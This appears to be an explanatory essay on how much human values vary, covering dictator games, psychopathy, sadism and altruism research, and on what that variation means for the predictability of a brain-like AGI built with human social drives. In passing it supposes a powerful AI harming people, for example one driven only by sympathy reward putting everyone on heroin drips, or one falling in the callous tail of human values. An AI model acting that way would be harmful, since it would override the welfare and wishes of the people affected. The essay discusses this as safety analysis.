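# How widely human values vary, and what that means for a brain-like AGI

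## The claim that a humanlike AI would be predictable

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI as capable as a human that learns and develops motivations on the same principles as the human brain. Engineers would build it by copying or reinventing the brain's methods of learning and motivation in software and letting the software learn, not by scanning a person's brain. Nobody has done this yet. Large language models, the leading AI systems of 2026, work differently. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation learning.

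Some researchers think the brain-like route is safer because a humanlike AI would at least be predictable. People have very long experience of living with human minds and almost none of living with any other mind as capable. But human minds vary, even with the same brain design. Some people give a kidney to a stranger, and others enjoy cruelty. How reassuring it is for an AI to be humanlike depends on how wide that variation is, and on where an engineered mind would fall within or beyond it.

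### How drives turn into values

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts without content, so its first outputs are random, and it learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds evolved reflexes and sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

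A hungry six-year-old has a biscuit, and the friend beside her has dropped hers. The child's Learning Subsystem holds everything she understands about the scene (what a biscuit is, who the friend is, that biscuits break in half), all of which she has learned since birth. Her Steering Subsystem contains none of these concepts, but it does its own crude processing of the senses, enough to detect sugar on the tongue and respond with a reward. That response to food is an innate drive, meaning a built-in source of reward or aversion. According to Byrnes, pleasure at a friend's happiness is another, though he has so far offered only a sketch of how a brainstem with no concept of a friend produces it.

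The reward function combines all the drives and scores what happens. If a child eats a whole biscuit, satisfying her hunger brings a large reward. If she gives half to a friend, who cheers up, she gets less reward from hunger but some from sympathy. Whichever act scores higher will be a little more attractive next time. Thirty years later, the same process may have led her to want to run a food bank or own a chain of bakeries. Explicit goals like these aren't built into the brainstem but develop through a long interaction between a person's drives and what they have learned.

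A brain-like AGI would have the same arrangement. Its source code would contain a slot for the reward function, where programmers could put whatever they liked, including hunger, sympathy, both or neither. The drives that matter most for how a mind treats others are the social instincts, which are behind sympathy, guilt, pride, loyalty, spite and similar feelings. An AGI with copied or edited versions of these instincts would be a social-instinct AGI. Its life experience, the counterpart to a person's childhood and career, would be everything it learns from after it starts running.

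Not all neuroscientists accept this picture. Byrnes thinks many in the connectionist tradition, which models the brain as a network that learns by adjusting its connections, would probably agree with him. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. He lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex comes with innate modules. If they are right, some of what makes people alike is built into the cortex, and engineers who copied only the drives and a general method of learning would build something less humanlike than they expected.

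### The case for the claim

People who work on AI usually warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into machines. A chess program does not resent losing, because nothing in it could produce resentment. In a 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly argued that this warning does not apply to a "neuromorphic" AGI, which imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They considered it legitimate, and even essential, to draw inferences from people to the machine where the causes of behaviour are the same. They did not extend this argument to other designs.

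According to Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they wanted designers to use existing knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the AGI's training. They also suggested that drives towards social interaction might be necessary for intelligence to develop. If so, any brain-like AGI that worked would, fortunately, be sociable to some degree. Byrnes rejects the idea that these drives are necessary, because some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts.

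David Jilk's *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* later made the argument more briefly, calling the approach a "devil you know" strategy. Jilk grants that much about children's moral development remains unknown, but argues that millennia of raising children and a century of psychology have taught us far more about it than anyone knows about moral development in an alien architecture. Neuroscientists make the same point in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what brain research could contribute, where they write of building "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with."

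Byrnes's view carries more weight because he regards brain-like AGI as a threat and expects it to go badly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) still grants that, other things equal, a human template has an advantage over something biologically unprecedented, because designers can draw on human experience when they try to list what might go wrong. For example, anyone who has seen people dehumanise an enemy or worry about a teddy bear's feelings already knows two ways an AGI's sympathy could miss its target, but nobody has comparable experience with a drive to predict share prices.

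Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, raised the oldest objections. They argued that even an exact emulation of a human brain might behave less morally than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. A machine that only resembles a brain, they argued, would also lose the safeguards of an exact copy. Jilk and his colleagues answered that proving things about any AGI will probably be hard. Jilk adds in his later essay that, without certainty, the approach people have the most experience with gains an advantage.

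A humanlike mind is probably easier to anticipate than an arbitrary one. But it may still be hard to anticipate, and being more predictable than an alien is little reassurance about something that might become very powerful. Seth Herd, one of the 2017 paper's four authors, wrote in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025) that he still endorsed much of the earlier paper's logic but not its rather optimistic conclusions.

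### An easy safety argument and a hard one

Byrnes separates two arguments for trusting a social-instinct AGI. The easy one relies on the human distribution, meaning how traits and values vary across people and how they go together. If the AGI falls within that distribution in every respect, then whatever we observe in people will hold for the AGI too. This argument doesn't require knowing how compassion works, just as people can trust new colleagues without knowing how the brain produces social instincts.

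In the hard argument, researchers would first work out how innate social drives combine with life experience to produce moral intuitions. They would then choose the drives and experience that lead to the character they want, and predict the result from those choices. Byrnes describes the knowledge this requires as a whole textbook that nobody has written.

He thinks the hard argument is the only one available, because the premise that an AGI would be humanlike "in every respect" is too demanding, and any one of several differences would make it false. An AGI is unlikely to grow up in a human body among human neighbours, and neuroscientists are unlikely to recover every social circuit in the brainstem. Engineers might also give it ten times as many virtual neurons as a skull could hold.

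Even if the premise held, the easy argument would show only that the AGI falls within the range of possible people, which includes torturers. The six-year-old who eats the whole biscuit while her friend cries is well within that range. So is the rare adult who would have knocked the friend's biscuit to the floor to watch her face. To show that the AGI would be safe, the argument would also have to establish which part of the range it comes from, and it doesn't.

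### What "predictable" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for knowledge of different things:

- The range of possible values. Before a girl is born, her parents can be fairly sure that she will care about food, company and other people's opinion of her, and that she will not devote her life to maximising the number of paperclips in the universe.
- This individual's values. Her parents cannot say in advance whether she will become generous or grasping. They have to wait and get to know her.
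- Conduct in new conditions. Friends who have known her for thirty years may still be wrong about what she would do in a war, or with a sudden fortune.

Knowing that an AGI is humanlike helps most in predicting the range of values it might have. Jilk expects the values of an anthropomorphic AGI to be broadly like ours, in that they would be many-sided, changeable, hard to put into words, and not reducible to one final purpose. If the AGI were a close enough copy of us, that would rule out much of what people fear from AI.

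Jilk concedes that we can't predict what goals an individual AGI of this kind would have. "We don't and can't know," he writes, any more than we know what our children will want as adults. Teachers could instil goals during its education, but it could change them and probably would. Jilk's hope, which is reasonable but far from a prediction, is that preserving humanity would be among the goals that last. He calls this "not all that crazy", provided the architecture and the upbringing are good enough.

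Bostrom and Yudkowsky's objection was about conduct in new conditions, and Minai (2025) takes it further in *Position Paper*. Like Jilk, he starts from the view that engineers should understand general intelligence through the only examples that exist, animals and humans, but his conclusion is much less reassuring. He argues that a generally intelligent agent produces its behaviour on the fly, in a world too complex for anyone to list the situations it will meet, and that its values can change as it learns. He concludes that the most anyone can ask for is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. His standard is well-behaved humans and trained animals, and he considers a universally trustworthy AGI no more realistic than a universally trustworthy person.

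Minai and Jilk can both be right, since they are mostly talking about different items on the list. A mind can be humanlike enough that we know roughly what sorts of things it might want, but not what it does want or how it will act when its circumstances change.

### Middle, tail or outside

An AGI could fall near the middle of the human range, in a tail (a rare extreme of the distribution), or outside the range. Near the middle, everyday expectations about neighbours and colleagues apply. In a tail, experience is of some use, but it comes from a small number of unusual people, and most of us have never knowingly met one. Outside the range, where no human has ever been, only the hard argument applies.

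The easy argument for predictability is that a humanlike AI's values would fall within the human distribution, which includes extreme values as well as typical ones. But the reassurance people take from this argument applies almost entirely to typical values.

A mind can be typical of humans in some traits and not in others. It might have ordinary curiosity, extreme patience, and, unlike any human, no need for sleep. It can also fall within the human range on every trait but combine them in a way no person ever has, so the distribution has to include how traits occur together. A mind can also be nearly human without being close to the human average. A commenter on Jilk's essay observed that an AI could be very close to the human mind, compared with all possible minds, and still resemble a patient in a mental institution.

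### Which human?

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, doubt that there is a standard human to copy. Psychologists commonly measure five broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone with a "typical personality" would be within, say, one standard deviation of the average on all five, and they suggest that such a person might not exist.

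That probably goes too far, but arithmetic supports a weaker version of it. On a bell curve, about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the five traits varied independently, the share of people within that distance on all of them would be 0.68 to the fifth power, or about 15%. With twenty such traits, it would be roughly one in two thousand. Real traits correlate, which raises these figures. Still, people who are average in everything are unusual, so an AGI "near the human middle" can only mean one near the middle on the traits that affect how it treats people.

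Nobody proposes to copy the average person. Dietrich and colleagues assume that builders will always want "the best" of human intelligence, and they point out that no one is best at everything, including moral problems. One proposal in the safety literature is to emulate the brains of particularly moral people. Mineault and colleagues consider Gandhi as a template, but note that genetically identical twins can lead very different lives, so a faithful copy that received different inputs might not turn out like the original. They prefer to keep the capacity for cooperation and for understanding other minds, and leave out the known faults.

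Selecting which human traits to give an AGI is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the AGI would be predictable. That claim relies on our experience with people, and each fault that designers remove or virtue that they strengthen makes the AGI less like anyone who has lived. A mind with every human virtue and no human vice would be unprecedented. A faithful copy of a real person would have a precedent, but it would also become whatever that person would become in an unfamiliar life.

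Whether calling an AGI "humanlike" should reassure anyone therefore depends on how widely human values vary, what makes them vary, and whether the values of an AGI built on the brain's principles would fall near the middle of that variation, in one of its tails, or outside it. It also depends on how much control the builders would have over where those values fall.

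## How much people differ in what they value

Economists have a laboratory version of the two children and the biscuit, called the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player some money, often about ten dollars, and lets that player decide how much to pass to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say and never meets the player, so a purely selfish player can keep everything without fear of revenge. Anyone who gives something away therefore seems to care about the stranger, or at least about behaving decently.

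### Dividing money with a stranger

Christoph Engel's meta-analysis *Dictator games* (2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred published papers. Players gave away 28% of the money on average, but about 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. The remaining 42% or so gave some other amount.

FORRT's *Dictator games*, a page in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce Engel's analysis, by Zhang and Ortmann in 2014. Their results matched his with one important exception. Engel had found that letting the player take money from the stranger, as well as give it, made no significant difference to giving, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it did. In an experiment by John List (2007), far fewer people gave anything once they could also take a dollar. Keeping all the money feels less mean when the player could also have taken some of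 the stranger's.

Framing can also make people more generous. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments in which players took money from the stranger instead of giving it. These players left the stranger about a quarter of a standard deviation more than players give in the ordinary game. So a single gift is a poor measure of a person's values, because that person might have given a different amount if the experimenter had described the choice differently.

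Even so, individuals differ much more than groups do. *Are women more generous than men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2021) uses the raw data for 15,016 players from 53 studies. Women gave on average 4 percentage points more than men, or 0.16 standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore about 25 percentage points, roughly six times the gap between men and women.

People are still generous when much more than ten dollars is at stake, though less so. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) asked 516 people to commit, before a lottery draw, to donating a share of the prize if they won. The prize was 5, 100 or 1,000 euros. The share fell as the prize grew, but people still pledged about a fifth of the 1,000 euros. The number who pledged half hardly changed with the size of the prize. But nobody pledged all of the largest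 prize, although giving everything is the most common choice in charity experiments with small sums.

This casts doubt on some claims about generosity. For example, *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* reports that about a sixth of participants valued a stranger's payoff above their own. Most of those people would probably have chosen differently if 1,000 euros had been at stake.

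Large sums do not make most people selfish, though. For the study *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 adults in seven countries, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Receiving a gift may have made them more generous, and "other people" includes more than strangers. Even so, $6,400 is a lot of money in Canada, and it is worth even more to people in Kenya.

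### Differences within and between countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, appetite for risk, trust, altruism, and willingness to return favours and retaliate for harm. To measure altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros people would give to a good cause, and how willing they were to give without expecting anything back. They had first tested their questions against choices people made with real money.

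Countries differed substantially, but those differences made up only about a tenth of the total variation. The rest was between people in the same country. Two neighbours in São Paulo can easily differ more in generosity than the average Brazilian and the average Swede do.

Research on broader values gives an impression of more agreement. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of data:

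- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries;
- representative samples from 19 European countries, with 42,359 people;
- representative samples from 62 countries, with 84,887 people.

Each set came from a different questionnaire about what matters to people, such as security, power, tradition or the welfare of those close to them. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and they rejected strong claims that culture determines values.

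The two findings are compatible. Nearly everyone can agree that kindness matters more than power and still disagree about how much to give up for a stranger. Rating a value highly on a form also requires no sacrifice. A man who tortures prisoners for a living may sincerely rank family and loyalty highest, and his answers would look much like his neighbours'. Surveys of values are good evidence of what people say is important, but weaker evidence of whom they would hurt.

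### The callous tail

Psychopathy is a trait that combines callousness, manipulation and weak remorse, often with impulsiveness. The standard measure is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. Many researchers use a self-report questionnaire instead to save time.

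Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of people outside prisons and clinics, with 11,497 participants in 16 samples. They estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy. But the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, and the estimate depended heavily on the instrument and on the people who took part:

| Method or group | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
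|---|---|---|
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of particular organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

Some of these gaps may be real. Managers and salespeople may be more callous than average, although that row comes from only three studies and 668 people. But much of the variation probably comes from researchers using different thresholds. Psychopathic traits are continuous, like height, so the share of people with psychopathy depends on where a researcher draws the line.

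The 21% came from a study of 261 Australian purchasing professionals, which counted people as having psychopathy if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average on a questionnaire. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, point out that this rule gives a rate of about 6.7% whenever scores follow a bell curve. If researchers calculate the average from the same population, they will get that rate even where psychopathic traits are very low overall.

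One estimate of how common psychopathy is used a personality questionnaire that 682 Spanish adults had completed. The researchers translated six definitions of psychopathy into traits the questionnaire measures. Under most of the definitions, a person had to be at least one standard deviation from the average, in the psychopathic direction, on about three quarters of the relevant traits. Between 0% and 1% of the sample qualified, depending on the definition, with a mean of 0.55%, or about four people. A looser standard, which required about 60% of the traits, raised the mean to 1.65%. Three earlier community studies with versions of Hare's checklist give a combined figure of 0.27% for the stricter standard.

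Those low figures have problems too. Psychology students recruited the Spanish sample from their relatives and friends, so it probably underrepresents people whom others avoid. Hare developed his checklist in prisons, and some of its items concern criminal history, so it may miss callous people who obey the law. Questionnaires avoid that problem, but they rely on people to describe themselves accurately, and psychopathic people often lie.

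A total score also mixes values with self-control. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality* separates psychopathy into meanness, which includes a lack of empathy, and disinhibition, which is poor impulse control. None of the prevalence figures measures meanness separately. A patient, well-organised person who cares about nobody could be as mean as anyone in the sample and still have a lower total score than someone more impulsive.

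A reasonable estimate is that between a few adults in a thousand and one or two in a hundred meet a strict definition of psychopathy, but a group that small can still do a lot of harm. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) cites research in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of Britain's population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years.

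### Enjoying other people's pain

A callous person doesn't mind if a victim suffers, while a cruel person wants the victim to suffer. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) needed a way to study cruelty in a laboratory without letting anyone be hurt. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, they offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The bugs had names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie), and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

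About 27% chose to kill the bugs and another 27% to help kill them, while 34% chose the toilets and 13% the ice water. The experimenters had deliberately made every alternative unpleasant, and many people mind cleaning a dirty toilet more than killing a woodlouse, so these results don't show that half of all students are sadists.

Among students who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hurting others, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another job. Among low scorers, those who killed bugs reported no extra pleasure. High scorers were also more likely to choose killing bugs, although this result was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs.

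In a second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent always chose not to. When blasting took no extra work, students who scored high on sadism or psychopathy were more aggressive. In another version, students had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. Students with higher sadism scores did more of this dull work to hurt an opponent who had never blasted them.

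Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, but their evidence for "only" is thin. Just 39 students took part in the version where the work was counting letters. When the researchers controlled for other dark traits, the link with sadism was no longer significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

Larger studies support the weaker claim that some people enjoy hurting others. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive towards both innocent targets and people who had provoked them. They also enjoyed the aggression more, provided they believed the target was suffering, but felt worse afterwards.

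In *Disentangling Counter-Empathy*, people read descriptions of harm and reported their reactions. Sadism scores correlated at a little over 0.2 with pleasant feelings about the harm, and at over 0.4 with willingness to inflict similar harm. These correlations are far from perfect, and people who say they would hurt someone might not actually do it.

These studies show that people who score higher on a scale tend to behave and feel differently from people who score lower. They don't show how many people are cruel, because any cutoff on the scale would be arbitrary. People's behavior also depends on the victim. In an experiment described in the review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them.

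Psychopathy and sadism also tend to occur together. In *The dark core of personality* (2018), Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler gave more than 2,500 people questionnaires on nine unpleasant traits, including egoism, spitefulness, psychopathy and sadism. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the rest, and a single factor, which the researchers named D, could account for much of the overlap. D is a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to general intelligence, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests.

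According to *Dark Factor of Personality*, someone with a high D might hardly notice the harm they do, might notice and not care, or might enjoy it. Hardly noticing is especially typical of psychopathy, not caring of Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation), and enjoyment of sadism. But D is a pattern in how people answer questions, so it doesn't prove that one mechanism in the brain produces all nine traits, just as a general factor of intelligence doesn't prove that there is one organ for thinking.

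### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Only a few hundred Americans a year, or one to two per million adults, give a kidney to a stranger. They undergo major surgery and accept pain, weeks of recovery and a small risk of death. Many never meet the recipient. Their sacrifice leaves little doubt about their generosity, unlike that of the player who gives away ten dollars.

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied these donors for more than a decade. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues compared 19 of them with 20 similar people who had not donated. The donors were better at recognising fear in faces, which people with psychopathy tend to find difficult. Marsh's group suggested that the donors might be at the opposite end of a continuum from people with psychopathy.

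A later experiment by the group measured how generosity changes with social distance. Participants chose between a larger sum for themselves and an equal split with someone else, ranging from the person closest to them to a near stranger. Most people give up less as the other person becomes more distant. Vekaria and colleagues (2017), in *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism*, found that the donors' generosity fell much less steeply, so their concern for others extended unusually far.

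The finding extends beyond kidney donors. Rhoads and colleagues (2023) compared six groups of extraordinary altruists, including liver and bone marrow donors, aid workers and heroic rescuers, with ordinary controls. The altruists valued other people's outcomes unusually highly. They were also more honest and humble, and felt less personal distress in emergencies. Other adults failed to predict this pattern when the researchers asked them what such altruists would be like. So people's intuitions about this extreme of human values are unreliable, even though they have the same kind of brain as the altruists and a lifetime's experience of other people.

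Counting donors underestimates how many people share their values. To give a kidney to a stranger, someone has to be healthy, know that this is allowed, find a hospital that will agree, and be able to take time off work. For every donor, there may be many others who would have donated if they had thought of it. The researchers also met the donors after they had decided to donate, and some in the later studies had already had the operation. That experience could change how people see themselves and how they answer questions about generosity.

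### Why the differences might be small

All this variation may be tiny compared with how much minds could differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), drawing on the evolutionary psychology of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Complex biological machinery, such as an eye or an emotion, needs many genes working together. If six genes were all necessary, and each was independently present in 10% of the population, only one person in a million would have the full set. Natural selection could hardly favour a gene that was useful so rarely. It can build complex machinery only in small steps, adding each new part when the genes that part depends on are already nearly universal.

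So in a species that reproduces sexually, everyone should have the same complex machinery, apart from differences between the sexes. People can differ in simpler ways, when a gene or two adjusts the machinery or breaks it. If Yudkowsky is right, no isolated tribe has an elaborate emotion that nobody else has. In a companion essay, he draws all of humanity as a small dot in a much larger space of possible minds.

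The argument is persuasive about the range of things people can want, and that range is the easiest thing to predict about a humanlike mind. A saint and a torturer would seem very similar to someone who had only met machines that wanted paperclips.

But the argument rules out extra mental machinery far more firmly than missing machinery. Evolution needs many genes to build a capacity for sympathy, but a single fault might disable it. Even without a fault, if the strength of sympathy varies between people the way height does, some will have very little, though everyone has the same machinery. Cruelty may not need new machinery either. Many people who would never torture anyone take some pleasure in a bully's humiliation, and a sadist could have a stronger or less selective version of that response. So even a small dot may contain minds that would treat the same stranger in opposite ways.

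### Differences of degree and of kind

Most of the measured differences are of degree. As a simplification, suppose that each person puts a weight on a stranger's welfare. Someone with a weight of 0.2 would pay up to 20 cents to give a stranger a dollar. A hyper-altruist has a weight above 1 and would pay more than a dollar. An entirely callous person has a weight of 0. A sadist has a negative weight, so she would pay to make the stranger worse off, much as the students put up with boring letter counting in order to blast an opponent.

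In real people, the weight varies with who the other person is, how much is at stake and how the choice looks, as the dictator games show. But the evidence on psychopathy fits the idea of a continuum. Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed several lines of research in 2021 and concluded that the data generally favour a difference of degree, rather than a separate category of people with psychopathy.

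A difference of degree can still reverse what a person does. Suppose three people can each press a button that affects a stranger but not themselves. A person who puts a weight of 0.01 on the stranger's welfare will press it if it helps him, and a person whose weight is -0.01 will press it if it harms him. A person whose weight is 0 has no reason to care either way. In an ordinary dictator game, all three would keep the money, and the experimenter would record them as identical. They would be among the 36% who give nothing, a group that must also include many decent people who just wanted the ten dollars.

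The best candidate for a difference of kind is the complete absence of a social instinct. Some people may have no sympathy or guilt at all, rather than very little. The smooth spread of psychopathy scores doesn't rule this out, because a total score adds up many different things. Some colour-blind people, for example, lack one of the three types of light-sensitive cell that most people use to see colour, which is a difference of kind. But if psychologists could test colour vision only with a questionnaire about clothes, paint and traffic lights, the scores might well form a continuum, and people missing a type of cell would be hard to tell from people who pay little attention to colour.

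## How one brain design produces different values

Questionnaires and dictator games measure values that decades of life have already shaped. An explanation of why those values vary so much has to start with the innate drives and then trace how genes, upbringing and chance affect them.

### Four social rewards

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes four rewards that he thinks explain much of human social life. Which one a person feels depends on whether their brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether the other person is thinking about them or about something else.

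| | Whatever the other person is thinking about | When the other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | **Sympathy:** their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | **Approval:** their liking and admiration feel good, their dislike and blame feel bad |
| Enemy | **Schadenfreude:** their suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad | **Provocation:** annoying them feels good |

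Byrnes calls this summary oversimplified, and nobody has measured how strong each reward is in a particular person. But the theory implies a good deal about how people would differ if those strengths varied.

A girl with very little sympathy reward would understand that her friend was crying, because her understanding belongs to the Learning Subsystem, but the crying wouldn't bother her. With a strong sympathy reward, her friend's tears would hurt more, which would give her a stronger reason to help but also a stronger reason to leave the room. Byrnes thinks people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that the choice depends largely on which feels better. The same strong drive could therefore produce a nurse or a man who can't bear to visit his mother in hospital. This may be why the extraordinary altruists, who gave away kidneys and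 rescued strangers, felt less personal distress in emergencies than other people.

Sympathy reward is also not enough to make someone good. According to Byrnes, it makes people want others to feel pleasure, but by itself it gives them no reason to care what causes the pleasure. A powerful mind with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

He thinks approval reward holds people back from this. It makes us care what others think of us and, in time, what we think of ourselves, which leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes, and social norms that feel like our own. Someone with very weak approval reward might be kind but see no point in keeping a promise. Someone with very strong approval reward could be vain, conformist or highly principled, depending on whom they admire. One teenager learns everything about Disney princesses because the cool older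 kids are into them, while another loves the films first and that love slowly becomes part of her self-image. If pride can attach to almost anything, an equally strong wish for approval could make one boy a scrupulous scientist and another a loyal gangster.

A person without schadenfreude reward would take no pleasure in a bully's humiliation, and one without provocation reward would never pick a fight for fun. Strong versions of both would make someone vengeful and quarrelsome, which isn't quite the same as cruel. The sadistic students in the noise-blast experiment worked to hurt an opponent who had done nothing to them. On Byrnes's theory, either their brains treated a harmless stranger as an enemy, or something outside the four rewards motivated them.

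Which people and animals set off these rewards therefore matters as much as how strong the rewards are. Byrnes suggests that the brain has innate cues for detecting other humans, such as faces, gait, speech sounds and soft touch. Because of these cues, people reliably care about their families and not about bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ on the cases in between. Some people care about the feelings of flies, and a person who has always thought of bees as little machines may change her mind after reading an essay, or after her friends change theirs. Two people with equally strong sympathy could treat a prisoner, a foreigner or a cow very differently.

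### How small differences grow

Suppose that the six-year-old with the biscuit gets 10 units of reward from eating all of it and 5 from eating half. If her friend's smile is worth 4 units to her, sharing gives her a total of 9, so she keeps the biscuit. If the smile is worth 6, sharing gives her 11, so she shares. A girl who values the smile at 4 would also share if a teacher's praise for sharing was worth another 2 units to her.

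The girl who shares gets invited to play, so she has more chances to find out what pleases other children and to enjoy pleasing them. The girl who keeps the biscuit may learn to eat quickly before anyone asks. A small difference in one drive has begun to give the girls different habits and friends, which will affect what each learns next. But many differences in drive strength would have no such effect, because a change to a drive matters most when two options are almost equally attractive. The girl who shares would do so whether the smile was worth 6 units to her or 60.

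Byrnes illustrates how hard the results can be to foresee with an imagined species of chess programs that are identical except for their inherited reward functions. One is rewarded only for checkmate, another gets a small bonus for enemy pieces on the right side of the board, and a third is rewarded only for capturing the enemy queen. Each learns by playing 40 million games against itself. Two programs with the same reward function would end up playing very similarly, but a habit such as luring out the enemy bishop would follow no simple pattern across the species. Many programs would have it, for many different reasons, and others with only slightly different rewards would not.

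*The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model* (Read, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of how one design can produce different personalities. The psychologists Stephen Read and Lynn Miller first published the simulation in 2002. All the simulated people have the same network. One layer of nodes represents their surroundings and another their bodily state, such as hunger or loneliness. Both feed into a layer of approach motives, including dominance, friendship and mating, and a layer of avoidance motives, including avoiding injury and rejection.

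The model calculates how much a person wants something by multiplying the strength of a cue in their surroundings by their bodily state. If a party offers company at a strength of 0.8 and the person's loneliness is 0.9, their desire for company is 0.72. If their loneliness is zero, the desire is zero, however much company the party offers. The motives in each layer compete, and the winners activate possible behaviours, which then compete with each other. The chosen behaviour changes the person's surroundings or bodily state, and the cycle begins again.

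The researchers create different personalities by adjusting how sensitive the approach and avoidance systems are, how important each motive is to begin with, and which associations the simulated person has learned. At the same party, one simulated guest heads for the crowd and another, with a more sensitive avoidance system, stays by the door. A third has the same sensitivities and starting motives as the first but has learned from past parties to expect rejection. When the researchers varied these settings across many simulated people and analysed their behaviour the way psychologists analyse questionnaires, they found a pattern like the five broad personality traits. The model also reproduced how one person's behaviour varies between situations.

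This shows that one architecture with adjustable settings can produce something like the variety of human personality. It is weaker evidence that real brains work this way, because Read and colleagues drew on research into personality traits when they designed the motives, which makes it less surprising that the model produced familiar traits. They also don't claim to have modelled the brain's detailed wiring. Their example motives all concern what happens to the person who has them. Testing Byrnes's theory would require adding a motive that responds to what happens to somebody else.

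### What twins can show

Researchers compare twins because no one can read the settings of a living brain. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Most twins of both kinds grow up together. The standard method divides the variation in a trait into a genetic part (h²), a part due to the shared environment that makes children in one family alike (c²), and everything else (e²).

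If genetic effects simply add up, the correlation between identical twins (rMZ) equals h² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins (rDZ) equals half of h² plus c². Solving these gives:

- h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- c² = 2rDZ − rMZ
- e² = 1 − rMZ

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, then h² is 0.5, c² is zero and e² is 0.5. In *Heritability*, a long review of this research, Byrnes says that studies of adults in rich countries usually find something close to this.

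Identical twins often differ substantially on a trait that is "half genetic". When two people's scores correlate at r, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them is √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations. This is 1.41 for two strangers, 1.22 for the fraternal twins and 1.0 for the identical twins. The same genes and the same home therefore reduce the typical difference by less than a third.

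Extreme scores are even harder to predict. If one identical twin scores two standard deviations above average on callousness, higher than about 98% of people, her sister has roughly a one in eight chance of scoring at least as high. A stranger's chance is about one in 44. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.

Some of the difference between twins is measurement error. Suppose that people who take the test twice get scores that correlate at 0.8. One person's two scores would then typically differ by 0.63 standard deviations. Correcting for this error raises the twins' correlation from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and lowers the typical difference between them from 1.0 to about 0.87 standard deviations.

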